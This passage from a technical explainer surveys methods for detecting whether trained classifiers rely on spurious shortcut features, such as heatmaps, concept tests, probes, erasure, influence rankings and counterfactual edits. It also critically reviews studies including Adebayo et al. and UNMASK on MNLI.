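| Untagged, shadow 0.5 | 1 | Tag 0, shadow 1 | Tag −1.5, shadow 0.2 |

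When the baseline is a blank film, the attributions for the untagged film do not show that the model uses tags, although the missing tag is the reason for the film's low score. A black baseline also gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in one of these pictures, since there was no square to highlight. To avoid this problem, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected feature, and for the class that the feature accompanies, which requires the auditor to suspect a particular feature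 first.

Reasonable methods can also disagree about features that work together. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, which go from a baseline of 0 to values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Another method, based on Shapley values from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the score. It gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

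*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which produced the heatmaps of the horse photographs, works backwards from the score. Each unit in a layer divides its share of the score, called relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units get relevances of 6 and 2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap whose values add up to the original score. The rule has several versions for different kinds of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because the attributions depend on how each network does the calculation.

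An auditor can add up the relevance scores within a region, such as the corner with the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher-vector model, this ratio was especially high on pictures of boats, which the model recognised mainly by the water in the lower half of the image. The model classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

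### Grouping the heatmaps

A heatmap concerns one prediction, and a model may use the tag in some pictures and the horse in others. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), the program that found the aeroplane padding, looks for recurring patterns in a large set of heatmaps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, for example every horse.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same shape and size.
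3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to judge how many groups there are. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher-vector model recognised horses in four ways. One group of heatmaps concentrated on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy groups the heatmaps, but a person has to look at the pictures to identify each pattern and judge whether it is legitimate, for example whether a hurdle is an acceptable clue to a horse.

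Some features, such as a digit's colour and shape, overlap in the image, and their heatmaps can look alike to a person. Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy can also group attributions from deeper layers, where a network tends to represent such features separately. In their example, half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset are red and all the remaining digits are white. The zeros fall into two clear groups, one that the model recognises by colour and one by shape.

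### Concept tests

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test for it by name, even if no single pixel or region corresponds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV) for this purpose. For the tag, the procedure would be:

1. Collect some films with a tag and some without. Kim and colleagues found 30 pictures enough for some concepts, and the pictures need not come from the training data.
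2. Run them through the model and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the tagged films, is the *concept activation vector*, *v*.
4. For each film in the class of interest, calculate how fast the class's score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
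5. Report the share of films for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses the gradient of the score *h* with respect to the activations *a*:

$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

If a layer had two activations, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), *S* would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because *S* is positive, slightly more of the concept would raise the score. If *S* were positive for 90 of 100 films of ill patients, the TCAV score would be 0.9.

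Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction many times, typically 500, with different random pictures as the contrast, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With so many runs, even a small difference can pass this test. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 independent runs would be highly significant. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes comparing the concept's scores with those of random directions, which seems a better safeguard.

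In two widely used image networks, TCAV confirmed some expected connections, such as stripes with zebras and red with fire engines. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which would be a concern in most applications. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The model often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, so the result gave a doctor a plausible explanation for its errors.

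The TCAV score counts how many films respond and ignores how strongly, so a tag that raised every film's score by a negligible amount would get a perfect 1. When many values of *S* are close to zero, a slight change in the direction can also flip their signs. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that the yes-or-no count can give the TCAV score a large variance. *CEBaB* (2022), which compares methods for explaining text classifiers, uses the size of *S* instead of the count.

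The direction may represent more than the intended concept, which is a more serious problem for an audit. In hospital A, where tags and illness occur together, a classifier trained to separate tagged from untagged films could learn a direction that partly represents illness. Moving along that direction would raise the pneumonia score even if the model ignored tags. Delzer and Bender recommend fitting the direction within one class, for example only on films of ill patients, which is the same remedy as for detectability.

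*Explaining Explainability* shows that concept vectors can be inconsistent from layer to layer, mixed up with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler alternative to training a classifier, which is to subtract the average activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. An auditor should probably try several layers and more than one way of finding the concept vector before drawing conclusions from a TCAV score.

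### Probes

A probe also starts with a model's activations but leaves out its predictions. The auditor freezes the trained model, records the activations of one layer for many inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them. For the tag, a linear probe would calculate

$$\hat z=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot a(x)+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the auditor would measure how often $\hat z$ is right on new films. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. Probing is thus a test of association like those in a data audit, with the activations in place of the raw input.

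A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8% in Belinkov's example, means little without a comparison. One baseline is to always guess the most common answer. Another is a probe on the same network with random weights, which can do well because even random activations preserve a lot of information about the input.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by training the probe on a *control task* with random answers. For a probe of parts of speech, each word might get an arbitrary category that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing about the language would help predict that category, so the probe could succeed only by memorising it for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92%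 on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, and most of its success could be due to memorisation.

Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones, which is one argument for using them. Belinkov also describes the opposing view, that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. An auditor who wants to know whether any trace of the tag survives needs a powerful probe, while a simple one is better for testing whether the tag is easy to read.

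A control task cannot show whether the model uses the property. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for the shadow and one for the tag, and the next layer calculates the score as 2 × shadow + 0 × tag. A probe would read the tag perfectly, but removing the tag would not change the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a network can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access.

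Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a property that did not help the model predict labels in training. They trained language inference models only on MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing would score 50%. With one type of model, the probe scored 82.8% after training on only past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training.

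Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started ordinary training with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for the same type of model was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% with pretrained vectors. Most current models are pretrained in some way, so a probe can easily find properties that the task did not require them to learn.

For the skin-lesion photographs, Drenkow and colleagues could recover the patient's sex from a trained task model with an F1 of 0.77. A helper trained directly on the photographs did about as well, at 0.74. Sex had almost no association with malignancy, so the task model had apparently kept information that was of little use for its task.

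### Erasing the property

One way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove that property from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a linear probe did at most one percentage point better than guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to the final part of BERT, which predicts words in a text, and measured how many words it still got right.

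Removing any directions can do damage, so they also removed the same number at random:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common answer | Words right before | Words right after random removal | Words right after erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
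| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical role (41 types) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

The probe could detect both phrase starts and parts of speech, but only erasing parts of speech hurt BERT's performance much. BERT's final part therefore seems to use parts of speech but not phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase starts.

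They also conclude that grammatical roles are important, but the evidence for this is much less convincing. Erasing grammatical roles meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, and random removal lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is still small, but it shows that a model can use a property slightly in one setting and apparently not at all in another.

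Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure across the six properties they tested, but six is too few to rule one out. By contrast, Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models were more likely to behave consistently with properties that were easier to extract. Ease of extraction may therefore be a clue that a model uses a property, but it can't replace testing whether the model does.

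Erasing a property with a linear method may leave traces that a more complex classifier could detect. It may also remove other information. If tags and illness are correlated, the directions that predict the tag may also carry information about illness, and erasing them would make the diagnosis worse even in a model that did not use tags. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the erased property back as a separate input and retraining the final part of the model. Accuracy recovered completely for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing the roles had removed other information too.

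### Ranking the training examples

Other methods trace a prediction back to the training data. An *influence function* estimates how the model's error on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more in training:

$$I=-\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\text{train})$$

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and each gradient shows how the loss changes with the model's weights. *H* describes the curvature of the average training loss around the final weights. A negative result means the training example helps the model predict the test example, and a positive result means it hurts.

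*H* is enormous for a large network, so Bacha and George mainly use a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, a small adjustment that reduces the error on one example also reduces it on the other. Bacha and George were less satisfied with influence functions, which tended to pick out the same mislabelled or unusual training examples for many different test examples.

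In either case, the result is a ranked list of training examples. For a tagged film that a model wrongly calls pneumonia, the top ten might all be tagged films of ill patients, and all from the same ward and scanner. The list does not show which of these shared features mattered, so a person has to notice the candidates and test them.

Bacha and George apply attribution to the influence score, which produces a heatmap of the parts of a training image that contribute most to the score. In one case, a model had mistaken a sheep for a dog. The two most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together, and the heatmap for the second concentrated on the dog. The method also worked for a test image of a sheep without the red square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the heatmap for the top one highlighted the square. A heatmap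 would be less helpful for a feature spread over the whole picture, such as blur.

### Editing the input

A counterfactual edit tests reliance itself. The auditor makes a copy $\tilde x$ of each input *x* with the feature removed and calculates the average change in the model's output:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[f(x_k)-f(\tilde x_k)\big]$$

For the linear model, removing the tag lowers the score by 3 on every tagged film. *CEBaB* makes the same comparison for text, measuring the effect of a concept as the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities.

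This is the most direct evidence of reliance because it doesn't depend on a theory of what the activations mean. It also separates features that usually occur together. In hospital A, for example, tagged patients are more often ill, but both versions of a film show the same lungs.

A good edit changes only the suspected feature. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the horse photographs, the relevance in that corner of the Fisher-vector heatmap disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same, so the edit had probably not disturbed anything else. They also changed the padding of the aeroplane pictures, which strongly affected the neural network's output and confirmed what SpRAy had suggested.

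An edit can mislead if the edited image looks unnatural. Like the zeros in the network traffic, a black box over the tag may change the prediction just because it is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to a common test of attribution methods, which alters the highest-ranked pixels and measures the drop in the score. A simple control is to put the same box over an unimportant part of the film. Filling the space with a plausible background is better, but the filling must not introduce a new clue.

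An edit can also fail to reveal reliance on a feature because another feature keeps the score the same. Suppose hospital A's films have both a tag and a distinctive border, and a model's score is 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. Removing the tag from one of these films leaves the score at 1 because the border remains. Adding a tag to a film with neither raises the score from 0 to 1. An auditor should therefore try both removing and adding the feature. In the pneumonia study, deleting the metal token might have had little effect even on a network that relied heavily on the hospital, since so many other regions also revealed which hospital the film came from.

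Averages can hide reliance as well. If a model learned the combination of scanner and corner, moving the tag from left to right would lower the score on images from the old scanner and raise it on images from the new one. The average effect could be zero even though every prediction changed. The auditor can detect this by examining the individual changes or averaging their absolute values.

The main limitation of editing is that someone must be able to name the feature and change it without changing anything else. Removing a tag is easy, but making an X-ray look as if it came from an older patient could also alter signs of disease.

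### One model at a time

With all these methods, the result for one trained model may not apply to another. The neural network that ignored the source tag differed from the Fisher-vector model in its training data as well as its architecture. The Fisher-vector model trained on the 2007 edition of the photograph collection. The network trained first on a much larger collection, which included several kinds of horse, and then on the 2012 edition. Lapuschkin and colleagues think training on the larger collection helped the network to recognise the animals themselves.

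The features a model relies on can also change during training. The same researchers trained a network six times to play the video game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the heatmaps, relevance appeared first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 rounds of training, it shifted towards the tunnels that let the ball through to the top of the wall. An auditor who examined the network after only 20 rounds would have missed its later reliance on the tunnels.

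A model may rely mainly on other features even when one feature perfectly predicts the label. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the caption was correct. They tested the networks on pictures without captions. All four recognised cabs mainly from the image, including the network whose captions had always been correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable.

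The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights, can affect how much the trained model relies on each feature. Suppose the tag and the shadow are either both present or both absent in every training film, and a linear model learns a weight for each. Standard gradient training changes the two weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them stays at its starting value. One model might end with a weight of 3 for the tag and 1 for the shadow, and another with the reverse. Both models give every training film the same score, but removing the tag lowers the score by 3 in the first model and by 1 in the second. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to repeat the diagnosis, even if the data and test accuracy haven't changed.

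## Do these methods find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Heatmaps have revealed a few shortcuts that nobody suspected, such as the tags on the horse photographs. We can't tell from those successes how many shortcuts the same methods miss. Finding out requires models whose shortcuts the experimenter knows but the auditor doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues built such models in 2022, and their results were discouraging.

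### Tags, stripes and blur

Researchers trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. For each task, they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, stripes or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

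Before trying any explanation method, the researchers added the signals to clean images to confirm which models were reliant on them (more than 85% of answers switched to the marked class) and which were normal (less than 10%). They also knew that a correct heatmap for a reliant model and a tagged film should highlight only the tag.

They scored the heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

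| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reliant on the tag, tagged films, against the correct heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged films, against the same heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant model against normal model, untagged films | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Model reliant on the blur, blurred films, against the correct heatmap | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

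(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.)

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient resembled the "correct" heatmap more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both models. Earlier studies found that methods of its kind hardly depend on the later layers of a network, so it may highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it.

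The comparison on untagged films simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has no film that shows it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not have alerted this auditor. That conclusion seems too strong for three of the methods, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the two models' heatmaps differed. But an auditor with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and a strange heatmap of an untagged film cannot show a tag. The researchers also report no comparison between two normal models, which would show how much heatmaps vary without the shortcut.

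The methods failed on the blur even when the films contained it. But the paper's appendix has a second table for the blur model, with values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy.

TCAV, the concept test, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between models that relied on a shortcut and normal models, so an auditor who did not think to test for a tag would have found nothing wrong.

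Ranking the training images by influence worked if the test image had the signal, because more of the top-ranked images then had it too. However, such rankings are often judged by the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. That share rose when the model relied on the signal, so the check made the faulty model look better.

A method called ACE avoids naming concepts by having a program cut the images into pieces and test the pieces that recur. Adebayo and colleagues tested only the cutting step, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A quarter of the images might still be enough for the tag to emerge as a recurring piece.

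### With and without a warning

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
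|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants with both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. Without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating only from 4 to 3, which means undecided. Participants who saw the influential training images gave the normal model a 3 as well.

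The warning alone helped little. Participants who received it and saw only the models' predictions gave the normal model a 3 and the reliant model a 4.

### Attributes that someone has recorded

The result for the blur suggests that people who inspect heatmaps will miss a cue that is hard to see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, replace the inspection with a statistical test over a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, requires a recorded attribute, such as the patient's sex, and works as follows:

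1. Take the model under audit and train two more. The balanced model learns the same task from data in which the attribute hardly predicts the label. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute.
2. Compute a heatmap from each model for every test image, divide it into regions, and rank the regions by their average attribution.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model.
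4. Calculate the correlation between the rankings of the audited model and the attribute model, after removing whatever the balanced model's ranking explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. If *T* is the audited model, *A* the attribute model and *B* the balanced model, and *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, then

$$\rho=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

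Suppose $r_{TB}$ is 0.5 and $r_{AB}$ is 0.3. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.15, the partial correlation is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all the agreement. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.79, which suggests that the audited model uses the same regions as a model that predicts sex.

Achara and colleagues tried this on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The face models had to recognise blond hair, and their 10,000 training pictures included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations, up to 2,000 of each, the correlation fell below zero for the faces and to about zero for the X-rays.

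A probe showed these differences much less clearly. For one type of network, it recovered gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the biased face model and 0.972 from the balanced one. The largest gap in any comparison was on the chest X-rays, where the AUCs for another type of network were 0.877 and 0.758.

OSCAR also maps the regions responsible for the correlation. When the researchers used these maps to weaken the suspect regions inside a face model and strengthen the relevant ones, accuracy on the group with the most errors rose from 21% to 75%. With shuffled maps, it averaged 21%. The same procedure raised this accuracy from 26% to 30% in one X-ray model and lowered it from 35% to 33% in another. The maps clearly located something important in the faces, but the evidence that they did so in the X-rays is weak.

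OSCAR can therefore respond to a cue that nobody can see. But someone must first think of sex as a possible shortcut and record it for enough images to train the extra models. OSCAR could not identify an unrecorded tag. It also needs images that line up with one another.

A single ranking for the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep a separate map for each image and sort the maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. One pattern in a face model was typical of blond men. Of the ten images that matched it best, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. They also fitted the patterns on half of the test images and used each pattern's error rate to rank the other half. The fifth ranked as riskiest contained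 substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

Covering the regions gave less convincing results. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and model, covering the regions that the maps marked as relevant to the task hurt accuracy more than covering random ones. Covering the supposed shortcut regions often preserved or improved accuracy. If those regions were the main source of the shortcut, covering them should also have narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. It did not do so consistently, and on pictures of land birds and water birds the gap widened.

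The researchers introduced all five associations themselves and worked with known attributes. Their method can reveal that a model uses an attribute in an unexpected way, but someone has to supply the attribute.

### Starting without a name

Bacha and George test something closer to the case where heatmaps failed in 2022. Their auditor starts with a misclassified picture of a sheep that doesn't contain the red square, then finds the square in the heatmap of an influential training image. The influence ranking contributes little here, because if every training picture of a sheep had the square, as their description suggests, any top-ranked sheep picture would have shown it. The useful information comes from the heatmap, but heatmaps can highlight conspicuous objects even when the model doesn't use them.

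Two further experiments partly answer that objection. As Bacha and George put the square in more of the sheep pictures, accuracy on ordinary sheep fell and the heatmaps gave the square more weight. In the other experiment, which used small photographs of everyday objects, they kept only the most influential 20% of a training image's pixels, trained the model on that image for one more step, and measured its loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The heatmaps therefore contain information about what the model learned from an image. But the auditor still needs an error to start from, and might not find one if every sheep in the test set had the square.

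SpRAy, which groups heatmaps, doesn't require the model to make an error or the user to name a feature in advance. It has found shortcuts that surprised its users, including the padding on the aeroplane photographs. Delzer and Bender tested it under harder conditions, with little data and very few examples that broke the association. They used it to sort images by whether they contained the planted feature, because most methods for correcting a model need those labels. They report that it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

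Imbalanced data can make a shortcut hard to find with SpRAy. If 98 of 100 ill patients have a tag, the heatmaps of the other two are too few to form a recognisable group. The remaining heatmaps may look much alike, with nothing to suggest that the model has another way of recognising illness. SpRAy is therefore likely to be least dependable where the association between tag and illness is strongest, which is also where the shortcut helps a model most.

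Delzer and Bender also describe programs that generate counterfactual images by changing a picture as little as possible until the model changes its answer. Nobody has to specify what to change. In their example, a model distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces in pictures with a watermark, which is usually bolder on the smiling ones. If the program gets the model to answer "smiling" by darkening the watermark and leaving the mouth alone, it has exposed the shortcut, whereas altering the mouth would show that the model uses a legitimate feature.

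The most consistently effective correction method that Delzer and Bender compared uses altered images. It relies on an expert to judge whether each altered image really belongs to its new class. Experimenters can replace the expert with an unbiased model, but success with that model doesn't show that a person would notice a slightly darker watermark.

### A long list of concepts

Another approach is to test so many concepts that the auditor doesn't need to suspect any particular one. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which matches pictures with descriptions, to find 50 images that show a concept such as "smiling". Their program then locates the concept in each image, covers it, and measures how much the audited model's output changes.

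To test the method, they planted a coloured block in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They raised the share of images with the block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10% and trained a classifier at each step. As the share grew, the gap widened between the classifiers' performance on images from a set that contained the block and their worse performance on images without it.

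Tokas and colleagues averaged the attributions of real concepts, 26 for faces and 103 for everyday scenes, rather than measuring the attribution of the block. These averages tended to fall as the classifiers came to depend on the block. The correlation between these averages and the accuracy gap was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. TCAV showed no significant relation on either dataset.

This is the only experiment here in which the warning came from concepts other than the planted one. If hiding each listed concept hardly affects a model, the model may be using something not on the list. But the fall in attributions was visible only by comparing a series of 11 classifiers, which an auditor with one model cannot do. Low attributions could also mean that the list omits a legitimate feature, or that several features can replace one another.

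Testing a long list of objects can also produce unexpected results. Tokas and colleagues tested 79 objects on ten programs that write captions for pictures of people. In eight of the programs, a toaster, which few auditors would have thought to test, was among the 20 objects that most favoured words such as "he" and "man". But the method works only for concepts with a location in the image, so it cannot test for lighting. Covering an object may also hide part of the person next to it.

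### Which methods can reveal something new?

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Shortcut in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR and the grouping of its maps | A recorded attribute | Planted and named |
| Hide and Seek | A list of concepts | Planted, but not on the list |
| Heatmaps of training images | A prediction to explain, such as an error | Planted |
| SpRAy | Someone who can interpret the groups | Planted, though earlier users found unsuspected ones |
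| Counterfactual images | Someone who can judge the changes | Planted |

The last three methods can lead an auditor to a feature that nobody has named. OSCAR can only confirm or reject a named attribute, and Hide and Seek can suggest that the list is incomplete but can't identify what is missing. Measuring success requires planted shortcuts, but the experimenters knew what they had planted when they looked at the results. The 2022 study is still the best evidence of what happens when people don't know what to look for.

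### What a list of suspects would add

A data audit could reveal many of these unknown shortcuts. The auditor could then use its list to choose concepts to test with TCAV, attributes to give OSCAR, and films for heatmaps. For the skin-lesion photographs, image height and width were near the top of the data audit's ranking by utility. Achara and colleagues chose the source of the photograph as the suspect attribute for the same collection, and their two sources supplied images of different sizes. An auditor who followed up the ranking could have found the same suspect without choosing it in advance.

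The list would be especially useful for signals like the blur. An auditor could measure the sharpness of every X-ray's background and compare it with the label. If a fifth of the hand X-rays were in the pre-puberty class, and all of those and no others had a blurred background, the blur would provide 0.72 bits of information about which X-rays belong to that class, the most any feature could provide. The auditor would have to think of measuring sharpness, but could include it in a standard list with brightness, image size and the contents of the corners, without suspecting blur in particular.

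A list of suspected features can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who already suspects the tag may take a heatmap that highlights it as confirmation, although the heatmaps of normal models highlighted it too. Once the tag is a known suspect, a better test is to add it to clean films and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues originally sorted their models.

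## How often does a trained model use the features that a data audit flags?

There is no general rate, because it depends on the task, the model and the way of testing. The most direct attempt to measure one is UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to search MNLI for text patterns. For each pattern that passes the statistical tests, UNMASK edits the pattern out of real examples and measures whether a trained model's predictions change.

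### From a rule to an edited sentence

GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. Each pattern comes with a line of Python that tests whether an example has it, for instance whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". Qwen3-32B checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites any that is faulty. This produced 625 candidates for MNLI, or 172 without the duplicates and those with broken code.

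Ravuru and Srivastava then filtered the list using Fisher's test, the false discovery correction and the repeat on held-out data. They also dropped any rule that applied to more than 90% of a label's examples, since it might be part of what the label means. They ranked the remaining rules by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

Those ten went through two tests on trained models:

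1. *Screening.* Take examples that have the feature but not the label it predicts, such as a hypothesis with "never" that is not a contradiction. Check whether the model chooses the predicted label more often there than among examples without the feature.
2. *Editing.* GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the feature disappears and the correct label stays the same. The rule confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

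A model counts as relying on a feature if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

One published edit shows how hard it is to remove a pattern completely. The premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis says that neither may, because "no one knows" the style. The edited version says that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". This edit passes the rule for negative words only because the rule's list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation in general could still respond to the edited sentence, so the measured effect may be too small.

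### Language inference

All ten MNLI rules passed the screening on both BERT and RoBERTa. In the editing test, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, with the same verdicts for three random seeds:

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change in probability (points) | Models that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
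| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negative word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
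| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

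(The average changes appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the three rules that only BERT relied on.)

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this rule is poor evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, more than for two of the rules that passed. The rule failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, and the researchers estimated that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough. BERT also relied on the broader rule about absolute words, which covers every example of the "always" and "never" clash except those whose premise also contains a negative word. I would therefore treat the result for this rule as inconclusive.

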